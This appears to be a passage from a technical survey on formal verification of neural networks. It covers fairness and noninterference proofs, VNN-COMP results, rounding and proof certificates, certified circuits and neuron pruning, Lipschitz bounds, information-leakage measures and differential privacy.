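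PyFair, the tool in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025), also pairs two networks but explores one path through them at a time. It is good at finding unfair pairs, but it can prove that none exist only if it explores every path, and the number of paths is its main obstacle. Zhang and Sun instead train networks so that they come with a fairness certificate.

Proving *global robustness* is nearly the same problem. A network is globally robust if any two nearby inputs in the domain have nearby outputs. In noninterference, only s may change, but it may change by any amount.

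Differential methods, the subject of *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), track the difference between the two runs directly. In the running example, the inputs to the first neuron are x + s and x + s′, so x cancels and their difference is s − s′. The difference between the neuron's two outputs lies between 0 and s − s′, because a ReLU can shrink a difference but can't enlarge or reverse it. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) instead adds case splitting to an earlier approximate method for pairs of runs.

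### How far verifiers reach in 2026

VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, gives each tool the same problems and hardware that costs the same. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that seven tools took part that year. In 2026, 13 did. α,β-CROWN won both years. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second in 2026. It solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner.

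The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on four sets of problems in 2026.

| Networks | Parameters in the largest | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The ACAS Xu problems show how much verifiers have improved. When researchers first published these problems, some took days to solve and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a time limit of under two minutes per problem.

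Each of the VGG-16 claims concerns changes to a particular photo, and some allow only one pixel to change. "Changing this pixel within this range never changes the label of this photo" is a noninterference claim whose domain contains only one x. Proving the same claim for all possible photos would be far harder, so the success on VGG-16 does not mean that verifiers can prove arbitrary claims about networks of that size.

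The transformers were difficult even though they had only two or three layers and three attention heads, and each pixel value could change by only 1/255. The benchmark's designers had also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear step at run time, so its scale doesn't depend on the input. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The competition results can't confirm these proofs, because the designers had removed images for which they could find a counterexample. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other problems.

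Until 2026, the competition's standard query format could not describe several runs of a network. The new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, can, and two new sets of ACAS Xu problems use it, each with 50 problems. The first set tests monotonicity by comparing two runs to check that an output moves in only one direction as an input rises. Four tools refuted all 50 claims. The second set's name suggests that it compares pairs of networks, and α,β-CROWN proved 46 of its claims and refuted 4. These results show that general-purpose tools can handle such queries, but not that they can do so for large models, because the original ACAS Xu networks have only 300 neurons and five inputs.

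The bounding step alone now works on much larger networks. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, November 2026) introduced Scepter, which precomputes the parts of the calculation that depend only on the network's architecture, so the resulting program can be reused for different weights and inputs. With DeepPoly, a widely used method based on linear bounds, Scepter analyzed a version of VGG-16 with 13.6 million neurons. The largest network that any competing DeepPoly implementation completed had about 968,000.

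Scepter computes the same bounds as before, only faster, so it will still fail to prove a claim if those bounds were too loose. The speed helps when a verifier has to bound many cases. In a test that split the input range, Scepter proved 68 claims on which an existing implementation timed out, taking at most 25 seconds for each.

For language models, the evidence is weaker. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, keeps the same top-ranked next token when the numbers that represent a text change slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 20 of 50 samples. Replacing a word would change these numbers far more. The method also multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor that the researchers chose by experiment. A factor of 1.5 produced some false certificates. A factor of 2 produced none in their tests, but this does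 not prove that it never will.

### Proxies for the source

A model that provably doesn't use an attribute can still produce very different results for different groups. Suppose a lender approves all applicants from certain postcodes and only those applicants. If 90% of applicants from one racial group and 10% from another live in those postcodes, those are also the groups' approval rates. Noninterference still holds, because changing only an applicant's race never changes the decision.

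A fair criticism is that the proof is sometimes worthless. If a developer deletes race from the inputs, it is automatically true that the race input does not change the decision, but the model can still use postcodes or first names instead. Urban and colleagues make this argument against simply removing sensitive attributes.

They address this by treating the proxy as a source too. If the second input in the credit example were a postcode instead of an age, LIBRA would find that it changes decisions on large loans. A developer can check any set of inputs this way, but someone has to choose the set, ideally using a causal model of how the inputs relate to the attribute. This approach has a limit, because income and education may also be correlated with race, and a model that no input may influence can only give everyone the same answer.

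Deleting an attribute also rules out its legitimate uses. A lender might be allowed to consider age for large loans but not for small ones. The model then needs age as an input, and a verifier can prove that age does not change the decision for loans below a certain amount.

### Rounding in the deployed model

Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers. In the earlier example of a proof that rounding broke, s had to be as large as 2²⁴, but a large weight can have the same effect when s is small. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so (0.1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ gives 0 instead of 0.1. Consider the network

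f(x, s) = ReLU(x + 10⁸s) − 10⁸s

with x and s between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic, the output is always x, and a verifier could prove that s has no influence. On a 32-bit computer, the output at x = 0.1 is 0.1 when s = 0 and 0 when s = 1. If the threshold is 0.05, s changes the decision.

This example needs an enormous weight. In the original running example, with x and s between 0 and 1, rounding can make the two outputs differ by only about a ten-millionth. That difference still makes a claim of exact equality false, but it is well within a tolerance of one millionth. For claims about decisions, the verifier can require every output to be at least a small distance from the threshold.

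A proof can also account for rounding. Urban and colleagues note that their theorem assumes real numbers, and that a sound analysis of the deployed program would need bounds designed for floating-point arithmetic. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, computes bounds that remain valid under rounding when it runs on a CPU.

Rounding also makes it hard to decide whether a counterexample is correct. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small margin, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a claim and the other gave a counterexample to it. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network in one fixed software environment. If the output misses the specification by no more than 0.0001, the tool gets full points, but the counterexample does not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner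 and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on the software.

A related problem is that verifiers usually take the network as an ONNX model, whose meaning is informal and keeps changing (Daggitt, 2026). The new standard, *VNN-LIB 2.0*, therefore states precisely what a verifier needs to know about a model format, without relying on a particular version of ONNX.

### Proofs that another program can check

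Verifiers are complicated programs and sometimes give wrong answers. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. Anyone can check a counterexample to noninterference by running the network twice, but when a verifier reports that none exists, users usually have to trust it.

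A proof certificate removes much of this need for trust. Take the perturbed network with all values between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.02, in the case where the first neuron is on and the second is off in both copies. The difference between the outputs is 0.01s − 0.01s′. The certificate consists of two multipliers, 0.01 for the fact that s ≤ 1 and 0.01 for the fact that −s′ ≤ 0. Multiplying and adding gives

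0.01s − 0.01s′ ≤ 0.01,

which is below the tolerance. A second pair of multipliers does the same for the reverse difference. The checker needs only simple arithmetic, plus a test that the cases cover the whole domain. It doesn't matter how the verifier found the multipliers or whether its search has bugs.

The drawback of certificates is their size, because a proof with a million cases needs multipliers for each case. VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, but Ladner and colleagues list them as a longer-term goal.

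The checker could also contain errors, or define the network differently from the software that runs it. TorchLean, a 2026 framework for the proof assistant Lean, addresses both problems. It uses one formal definition of a network to run and verify it, models 32-bit arithmetic explicitly, and checks certificates produced by bound propagation. Its guarantees apply to a model deployed through other software only if that software performs the same operations in the same order, since changing the order can change the rounding.

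## Solver proofs that neurons or subgraphs do not matter

A verifier has to compute a range for every neuron on the way to the output, so it can also prove claims about a network's internal parts. Much of this work began as an effort to make networks smaller without changing what they compute.

### Neurons that are always zero

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are meant for drones with little memory, so engineers want them as small as possible. The usual method, pruning, deletes the connections with the smallest weights and then retrains the network to recover lost accuracy. Pruning does not guarantee that the smaller network behaves like the original. *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a verifier to find neurons that output zero on every input.

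Weight size can be a poor guide to which parts of a network are useless. Suppose neurons v₂ and v₃ always have the same value, and a later neuron computes v₄ = v₂ − v₃. Then v₄ is always 0, so deleting it changes nothing. But if all the weights have the same size, pruning by weight cannot single out v₄.

Their tool, NNSimplify, works in three steps:

1. Run the network on 20,000 random inputs and rule out every neuron that is ever nonzero.
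2. For each remaining neuron, ask the verifier whether any input can make it nonzero. The query leaves out all later layers, since they cannot affect the neuron.
3. Delete every neuron that the verifier proved to be zero.

The team tried this on 45 ACAS Xu networks with 300 hidden neurons each. Random inputs activated all but 1,069 of the 13,500 neurons, leaving those as candidates for removal. With a limit of four hours per query, the verifier proved 535 of the candidates removable, disproved it for 15 and ran out of time on 519. The 535 are about 4% of all the neurons. The largest reduction in any one network was 29 neurons, or nearly 10%. Even if all 519 unresolved neurons were removable, the total would be under 8%.

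The verifier could not express "nonzero", so the query tested whether a neuron could reach 0.01. A proof therefore shows only that the neuron stays below 0.01, and deleting it could in principle change the next layer slightly. But other thresholds gave almost the same list of neurons, so most of the neurons on it are probably exactly zero.

Neurons that are zero on every input can safely be deleted together, because removing them does not change any sum in the next layer or in the layers after it. The proofs do not show that the output would stay the same if these neurons were active.

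### Four kinds of redundancy

Lahav and Katz extended the method to neurons that are not always zero. They replace a neuron's ReLU with a linear function, so the weighted sums before and after it can merge into one. For example, if v = 2x + 1 and u = 3v + y, then u = 6x + y + 3, and v can be removed. They define four conditions under which such a replacement is acceptable.

A neuron is *phase-redundant* if the input to its ReLU never changes sign on the domain. In the running example, with x and s between 0 and 1, ReLU(x + s) is always on and ReLU(−x − s) is always off. Calling the first neuron "redundant" is misleading because it carries x to the output, and after the merger a direct connection carries x instead. Among phase-redundant neurons, only those that are always off support a claim that the neuron doesn't matter.

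A neuron is *forward-redundant* if replacing it changes some later values but the changes cancel before the output. Let y = ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, and let the network return ReLU(y + 2) − ReLU(y + 1). At x = 1, the output is 3 − 2 = 1, and replacing y with 0 gives 2 − 1 = 1. The output is 1 for every x, whether or not y is replaced.

A neuron is *result-preserving redundant* if replacing it never changes which label scores highest. In an example from the paper, label 1 scores highest for all inputs above 0.1, and one neuron is active only above 0.2, where it increases label 1's lead. At an input of 0.5, label 1 scores 1.3 and the other label 0.3 with the neuron, compared with 1.0 and 0.6 without it.

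To check forward or result-preserving redundancy, the verifier searches for an input on which the original network and a copy containing the replacement give different outputs or different winning labels.

Finally, a neuron is *relaxed-redundant* if some linear function stays within a chosen distance of its ReLU. Checking this requires no solver query, because a formula gives the best linear function and its error.

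### The best straight line for a ReLU

Suppose the ReLU's input z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive. Both the ReLU and its replacement are linear on [l, 0] and on [0, u], so the largest error occurs at l, 0 or u.

Start with the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). It is exact at both ends and too high by −lu/(u − l) at 0. Lowering the line by half this amount spreads the error evenly:

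line(z) = uz/(u − l) + e, where e = −lu/(2(u − l)).

The error is now e at all three points. For z between −2 and 2, the line is z/2 + ½ and e is ½.

No other line has a smaller maximum error. If another line had an error smaller than e at both ends, it would be less than e below the original joining line at 0, where the joining line's height is 2e. Its height at 0 would then be more than e, and because the ReLU's value there is 0, its error would also be more than e.

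The error is small when a neuron almost never switches, such as about 0.005 when z ranges from −0.01 to 2. But later layers multiply these errors by their weights. On the ACAS Xu networks, allowing an error of 0.001 per neuron raised the share of removed neurons from 4.2% to 4.6%, with a bound of 2.64 on the output error. Allowing 0.01 raised the share to 4.9% and the bound to 525. Lahav and Katz describe these bounds as far from tight, so the true errors may be much smaller.

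### How much comes from splitting the domain

Lahav and Katz report in their introduction that their method can shrink networks by up to 71% while keeping the outputs the same within a tolerance. Almost all of that reduction comes from splitting the input domain. They divided the range of each of the five inputs into eight parts, giving 8⁵ = 32,768 boxes, and simplified a separate copy of the network for each box they examined.

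| Domain | Neurons removed | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 4.2% | The output |
| One box, average of 50 | 70.2% | The output |
| The same boxes, with result-preserving removals | 82.5% | The winning label |

About a fifth of the phase-redundant neurons in the boxes were always on. The rest, roughly 55% of all neurons, were provably off throughout a typical box. Each proof covers only its own box, so a neuron that is off in one box may be essential in another.

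In some boxes, the method removed every neuron and left a single linear function, while in another it removed only 58%. Splitting the input space into boxes is practical here because the networks have only five inputs. For an image with 784 pixels, just halving each pixel's range would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

Removals that each preserved the result did not always preserve it when combined. For each box, the tool first proved that certain neurons could each be removed on their own. It then used random inputs to select a set that seemed safe to remove together, and ran the verifier to try to prove that removing the whole set preserved the result. The proof succeeded for 75% of the boxes checked.

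### Why separate removals do not add up

Let two components a and b both equal x, with x between 0 and 1, and let the network return max(a, b). Setting a to 0 gives max(0, x) = x, so a is removable, and by the same argument so is b. But setting both to 0 makes the output 0 instead of x. Each proof holds only if the other component keeps its normal value, so the two proofs together do not establish that both components can be removed.

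Bounds on the influence of separate components can be added if they meet a stronger condition, that each holds whatever values the other components have. Suppose that changing a never moves the output by more than δ₁, whatever value b has, and that changing b never moves it by more than δ₂, whatever value a has. Then changing a and then b moves the output by at most δ₁ + δ₂ in total. In the example, the claim about a is false for small δ₁, since the output equals a when b = 0. A proof that a group of components has no influence therefore has to cover the whole group at once or let the other members vary in each separate proof.

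### Certifying a circuit

Hadad and colleagues take the whole group at once. They choose a circuit and prove that everything outside it, which we can call the rest, has little effect. Let f(x; r) be the output when the circuit runs on input x and the rest has activations r. Let r(z) be the activations that the rest has when the full model f runs on z. They certify two properties over a region of inputs z:

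- **Input robustness:** |f(z; 0) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every z in the region. With the rest set to zero, or to other constants, the circuit still tracks the model.
- **Patching robustness:** |f(x; r(z)) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every z in the region. The input x is a fixed reference input, and the rest takes any values that the model produces in the region.

Each property needs its own two-copy encoding. For input robustness, the full model and the circuit receive the same z, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs. For patching robustness, the circuit runs on x, but the components outside it take their activations from the full model's run on z. The verifier compares the result with f(x), which is known in advance. Proving both properties together takes three copies.

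A greedy search finds the circuit by starting with the full model and working backwards from the output, removing each component if the verifier can still prove the property without it. The search tests each removal with the earlier ones already made, so the problem with max(a, b) does not arise. Once it had removed b, it would have to keep a.

The team tested this on four small image networks with 8 to 72 components each. The components were neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters in the others. Each circuit had to work for regions around three reference images. The comparison method ran the same greedy search but tested each removal only on the reference images. In the table, "held" is the share of the comparison method's circuits that were input-robust. The certified circuits are all input-robust by construction.

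| Network | Components | Sampled circuit: size | Held | Certified circuit: size | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |
| MNIST (digits) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |

The sampling search took less than a second, but it is a weak baseline because it used no perturbed images. Circuits from a search that tested thousands of perturbed images would probably hold more often.

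For patching robustness, the comparison circuits came from searches that set the rest to zero or to its average activations.

| Network | Zero: size | Held | Average: size | Held | Certified: size | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 57.1% | 5.4 | 63.3% | 5.4 | 3 min |
| MNIST | 20.0 | 58.0% | 19.2 | 55.7% | 17.0 | 12 min |
| GTSRB | 32.6 | 38.0% | 33.4 | 40.5% | 34.3 | 48 min |
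| CIFAR-10 | 65.1 | 46.4% | 64.1 | 33.3% | 65.6 | 90 min |

These percentages leave out circuits on which the verifier ran out of time, which for CIFAR-10 was 31% of them.

### What the certificates prove

Patching robustness is a form of noninterference with a tolerance, where the source is the rest of the network. Any two permitted settings of the source each give an output within δ of f(x), so the two outputs differ by at most 2δ.

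However, the permitted settings are very limited. In the experiments, z was always a near-copy of the reference image. For MNIST, no pixel could change by more than 0.01. The neurons outside the circuit therefore took only the values they have on almost identical pictures of the same digit. The certificate doesn't cover activations from a picture of a different digit, which might change the output completely, or patching at any input other than the three references.

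Even an empty circuit can meet this standard, which would imply that no part of the network matters. This happened in one run of a separate MNIST experiment that required both properties, where the search for the smallest circuit returned one with no components. The researchers left that case out of their results.

Small regions also explain why the certified MNIST circuits in the patching table are smaller than the others. Setting a neuron to zero usually disturbs the network more than giving it a value from a near-copy, so the zero and average searches had to keep more neurons. This advantage disappears with larger regions. When each pixel could change by 0.05, the certified circuit for patching grew from 17 neurons to 23, and the one for input robustness averaged nearly 29, almost the whole network.

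What a certificate guarantees also depends on the tolerance, δ. The input-robustness experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 used δ = 2 and checked only the score of the correct class. If the other scores stay the same, a rise of 2 multiplies the odds of that class by about 7. But the other scores can also change, so the certificate does not guarantee that the circuit and the model choose the same class. Hadad and colleagues also tried requiring the winning class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. On MNIST, 73% of the sampled circuits met this condition. All of the certified circuits met it, but they needed 12 neurons on average instead of 5. The CIFAR-10 patching experiment used a much stricter tolerance, δ = 0.1, and the search could exclude only about 6 of the 72 filters.

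### Four meanings of "minimal"

A smaller circuit leaves more of the network in the rest, so it supports a stronger claim about what doesn't matter. But there are several ways for a circuit to be as small as possible. Hadad and colleagues illustrate them with the exclusive-or circuit from the first section. Its six parts are

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0,

where ⊕ is exclusive-or, and combining all six gives x₂.

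| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one part is indispensable | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

The locally minimal circuit still works if v₂ and v₃ are removed together. The subset-minimal pair works because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, but v₁ alone would also work.

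The stronger kinds of minimality generally take more queries. With n components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about log₂ n queries. Repeating the greedy search until no single component can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit, but may take around n² queries. In the exclusive-or circuit, a greedy search that starts with v₆ removes it and then gets stuck with the other five parts, because removing any one of them makes the output wrong. The same can happen in an ordinary ReLU network. For x between 0 and 1, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x returns x. Removing any one of its three terms changes the output, but removing both ReLU terms together does not.

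### When a greedy search cannot get stuck

One pass of the greedy search is guaranteed to end with a subset-minimal circuit if the property is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. Suppose the search ended with a circuit C, but a smaller circuit C′ inside it also worked. Take a component that is in C but not in C′. When the search tried to remove it, everything in C′ was still there, so by monotonicity the remaining circuit worked. The search would then have removed the component, so it could not be in C.

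The exclusive-or circuit is not monotonic, since v₁ works alone and adding v₂ breaks it. The circuit for max(a, b) is monotonic, because a and b each work alone and also work together. Monotonicity prevents a search from keeping a group that it could have dropped. But even with monotonicity, separate proofs that a and b are removable don't show that both can be removed together, so the search still has to recheck after every removal.

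Hadad and colleagues prove monotonicity for circuits that must satisfy both robustness properties, under two conditions. The patching region must contain the input region, and activations must mix freely, meaning that if two components reach certain values on different inputs, some single input produces both values. A component that joins the circuit takes its normal value instead of a patched one. If activations mix freely, the proof for the smaller circuit already covered the resulting combination of values.

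Real networks are unlikely to meet the mixing condition. In the running example, with x and s between −1 and 1, ReLU(x + s) and ReLU(−x − s) can each reach 2, but they are never both positive. The argument also relies on each component in the circuit having its full-model value, which may not be true if patched components feed into it. These objections affect only the claim that a circuit is minimal. The verifier checks robustness separately, and that guarantee does not depend on monotonicity.

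For monotonic properties, we can also calculate a lower limit on a circuit's size. If removing a group of components breaks the property, every working circuit must contain at least one member of that group. For max(a, b), removing both components breaks the property, so every working circuit must contain a or b. The team collected such groups of up to three neurons in the MNIST network, which took thousands of queries per image. The lower limit is the size of the smallest set with a member from every group, and some of the greedy circuits matched it.

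### Certificates for the search instead of the circuit

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives guarantees for much larger models, including GPT-2 Small and the image classifier ResNet-101. These guarantees are statistical and address a different question: whether a slightly different choice of examples would change the discovered circuit.

The method deletes each example with probability p, runs an existing circuit-finding algorithm on those that remain, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component only if the algorithm selects it with probability above a threshold τ, and certifies it as excluded if the algorithm leaves it out with probability above τ. With 99.9% confidence, these decisions stay the same after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

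r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

For images, the team used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives 1.17. This rounds down to r = 1, so the certificate covers a change to one example. Larger sets of examples allowed values of r up to 59.

A component "certified out" may still influence the model, because an algorithm that returned the same arbitrary circuit every time would get a perfect certificate. In the image model, the excluded channels do have an effect. On ordinary photos, the full ResNet-101 was right 78% of the time, while the certified circuits, each tested on images of its own class, were right 95% of the time. Removing channels that had no influence could not have changed the accuracy.

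On three language tasks with GPT-2 Small, the method produced circuits with 38% to 75% fewer connections than those from the underlying algorithm, and the same perfect accuracy. This is evidence that the algorithm had been including connections the tasks don't need, but it isn't a proof about the model.

### Attempts on transformers

Solver proofs about circuits have mostly been limited to small models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of scaling proof and verification techniques to modern transformers. Attention is a particular obstacle because it multiplies activations by each other, and solvers handle linear arithmetic much better than such products.

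Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, got around this by changing the model. Somani started with a model the size of GPT-2 Small, trained with sparsemax attention and a piecewise-linear activation function in place of the usual ones. Somani then removed its normalisation, replaced selected attention heads with short programs that compute the attention pattern from the words and their positions, and further trained only the weights through which these programs read and write. The model's perplexity on web text rose from 24.7 to 25.6 in this last stage.

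The task was to close a quotation with the matching single or double quotation mark. The final circuit has three connections, which run from the word embeddings through the first feed-forward layer and one program head to the output. A solver proved that, with everything else set to zero, the circuit chooses the right mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. It also proved that the choice stays the same under any change of up to 0.01 in each entry of the final residual vector. The whole verification took 67 seconds.

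One can check the choices on 1,280 prompts without a solver by running the circuit on each. The solver adds exact arithmetic and the guarantee about continuous changes. Somani limits the claim to the modified model and the listed prompts, and reports a counterexample outside the list. The proof also fixes the rest of the model at zero, so it does not show that the choice would stay the same with other activations there.

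Earlier attempts to find an exact circuit by searching for one, rather than building it, had failed, for example on the closely related task of choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket. The first circuit was right on all the prompts used to find it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A second search, with more prompts, found a circuit that was right on 255 of 256. A third reached 512 of 512, but only by keeping all 144 attention heads. Near-perfect agreement on new prompts therefore did not mean that the model had a small exact circuit.

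The quotation task also contains a real case of max(a, b). Before installing any programs, Somani set the two attention heads selected for the task to zero, and the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, because another route through the model could do nearly the same job. In the finished model, the circuit still works when that route is removed, and the route mostly works if the program heads are removed instead. But when the other route is already gone, removing the program head from the three-connection circuit leaves only 640 of 1,280 answers correct, which is no better than guessing.

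## Bounds on how much influence remains

Exact noninterference is usually false for a trained network, and solvers that test whether influence stays within a chosen tolerance work best on small networks. The alternative is to compute a provable upper bound on the influence. The bound can apply to how far the output moves, how many bits of a secret it reveals, how much one person's data changes the odds of an answer, or how well a simple predictor can recover a concept. Influence in the same network can be low by one of these measures and high by another.

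### Sensitivity as a graded label

A network f has sensitivity K to the source s if

|f(x, s) − f(x, s′)| ≤ K × |s − s′| for every x, s and s′ in the domain.

The smallest such K is the Lipschitz constant of f with respect to s, and a constant of 0 means exact noninterference. If s varies over a range of width 1, the output changes by at most K, so s cannot change a decision when the output is more than K from the decision threshold.

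The graded labels described earlier can carry this number. Give x the grade 0 and s the grade 1. A weighted sum of values with grades k₁, k₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … then gets the grade

|w₁|k₁ + |w₂|k₂ + …,

and a ReLU keeps the grade of its input because it never enlarges a difference. In effect, the rule multiplies the absolute weights along each path from s and adds up the results. For the perturbed network, f(x, s) = ReLU(x + s) − ReLU(−x − s) − 0.99s, this gives the earlier bound of 2.99, against a true constant of 0.01. With x and s between 0 and 1, that bound is too loose to certify any lending decision.

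Reed and Pierce's *Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger* (2010) presents a programming language whose type system guarantees privacy by tracking sensitivity. *Graded* types cover both sensitivity and ordinary security labels. According to *Graded Modal Dependent Type Theory* (2020), graded type systems share the idea of annotating each variable with a value from a set that has its own addition and multiplication.

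### Tighter sensitivity bounds

For deep networks, the quickest method multiplies one number per layer:

K ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖Wₙ‖,

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix W can lengthen a vector. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls this the trivial bound. If every layer really amplifies changes by half of what its norm allows, the bound for 12 layers is 4,096 times too large.

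LipSDP, a method from 2019, uses a fact about pairs of runs. If a neuron's incoming sum changes by d, its output changes by some v between 0 and d, so v(d − v) is never negative. A solver looks for the smallest t, and multipliers λ₁, λ₂, … that are at least 0, such that

(change in f)² ≤ t × (change in s)² − λ₁v₁(d₁ − v₁) − λ₂v₂(d₂ − v₂) − …

for all possible values of the changes. Since the subtracted terms are never negative, K is at most √t. For the perturbed network, multipliers of 2.02 give t = 1.0201 and a bound of 1.01. This is much better than 2.99 but still about 100 times too large, because the method allows both neurons to respond fully at once, which no input can cause.

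Restricting the inputs to a smaller domain can remove the remaining slack in the bound. When x and s are between 0 and 1, the first neuron is always on and the second is always off, so the bound becomes 1 + 0 − 0.99 = 0.01. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) uses this kind of local information and can bound the effect of a chosen input on a chosen output, which is what a proof of noninterference requires. Its bounds approach the exact derivative as the region shrinks.

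Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes LipMIP, which computes it for ReLU networks on bounded domains but needs much more computation. According to the same paper, sampling methods such as CLEVER often give close estimates but no certificate. LipSDP is a compromise. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), its bounds are often tight but its memory use grows with depth, and a faster related method, ECLipsE, gives bounds that are nearly as tight.

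Most of this work concerns feed-forward networks. Standard attention multiplies activations by each other, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs. A bound for a transformer therefore needs a limited input domain.

### Leakage in bits

Low sensitivity does not protect a secret from someone who sees the exact output. Suppose an observer knows that x is 0.3 and sees the perturbed network return 0.3072. Subtracting 0.3 and dividing by 0.01 gives s = 0.72, so the output reveals the secret completely.

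Rounding the output to one decimal place can reduce how much it reveals about s. At x = 0.3, the rounded output is 0.3 for every s between 0 and 1, so it reveals nothing about s. But at x = 0.345, the rounded output is 0.3 if s is below 0.5 and 0.4 otherwise, which reveals one bit when both cases are equally likely.

Quantitative information flow measures such leaks as lost uncertainty. If the secret S takes the value s with probability p(s), its Shannon entropy is

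H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

and the leakage is H(S) minus the average entropy that remains after the observer sees the output. Min-entropy instead concerns an attacker with one guess. Its leakage is

log₂(chance of guessing S after seeing the output / chance before).

The two can differ a lot. Suppose the secret is a whole number from 0 to 255, with each value equally likely. Program A prints the secret if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise prints 1. Program B prints only whether the secret is odd or even.

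| Program | Shannon leakage | Min-entropy leakage | Chance of guessing the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.17 bits | 5.04 bits | 12.9% |
| B | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.8% |

The programs look almost equally safe by Shannon entropy, but A reveals the whole secret one time in eight. Min-entropy is the better measure if a single correct guess is enough to cause harm.

The probabilities are often unknown, but *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (Phan, 2015) explains that, for a deterministic program, the largest possible leakage by either measure is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. A yes-or-no decision therefore leaks at most one bit. For a network's 32-bit score, the limit is usually too high to be useful. Leakage from repeated yes-or-no answers can add up, as with the PIN. Someone who can choose x and keep asking whether x + 0.01s exceeds 0.5 can keep halving the range that contains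 s.

Measuring the maximum leakage is thus a counting problem. Showing that a program has more than N outputs takes N + 1 runs, so two copies are no longer enough. A tool by Heusser and Malacaria combined N + 1 copies and took hours to analyze programs from the Linux kernel. Phan's later method, which counts solutions to logical formulas, reduced this to seconds.

Approximate counting makes larger problems manageable. The counter adds random parity conditions, such as "bits 2, 5 and 9 contain an even number of ones". Each condition removes about half the remaining solutions. If 8 solutions remain after 7 conditions, the estimate is 8 × 2⁷ = 1,024. Repeating this gives an estimate within a chosen factor of the true count, with a chosen level of confidence.

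The solutions could be the values of x at which two copies of the network with different secrets make different decisions. The count then measures how often the secret changes the decision. For the lender's strip, that is about 1% of applicants. The method suits binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, because they translate directly into Boolean formulas, while ordinary networks produce far larger formulas.

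### One person's training data

Training records can also be the source. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can change the probability of an outcome. A randomised procedure A is ε-differentially private if

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O]

for every set of outcomes O and every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. At ε = 0, the two distributions are identical, which is probabilistic noninterference. At ε = 0.1, adding someone's record could raise the probability of an outcome from 50% to at most about 55%.

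The usual way to achieve this is to add noise in proportion to the result's sensitivity. *Linear Dependent Types for Differential Privacy*, by Gaboardi, Haeberlen and colleagues, defines sensitivity as the most a result can change when someone adds or removes a record. Adding a patient changes a patient count by at most 1, so for ε = 0.1, noise with an average size of 10 is enough. Reed and Pierce's type system automates this reasoning for database queries.

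Training a network involves thousands of steps that each depend on the data. DP-SGD, the standard method for differentially private training, adds noise to the gradients, which can make the model much less accurate. The privacy proof usually has to allow for more leakage than really occurs.

In *Verification of Neural Networks' Local Differential Classification Privacy*, Reshef, Kabaha and colleagues (2023) ask instead whether an ordinary network already hides each person's record. Let N be the network trained on the full dataset, and N₋ᵢ the network trained with the same random seed but without record i. The property holds on a set of inputs if N and every N₋ᵢ give all of those inputs the same label. If the set contains one applicant with every possible value of gender, the property means that neither changing the applicant's gender nor removing any single training record changes the decision.

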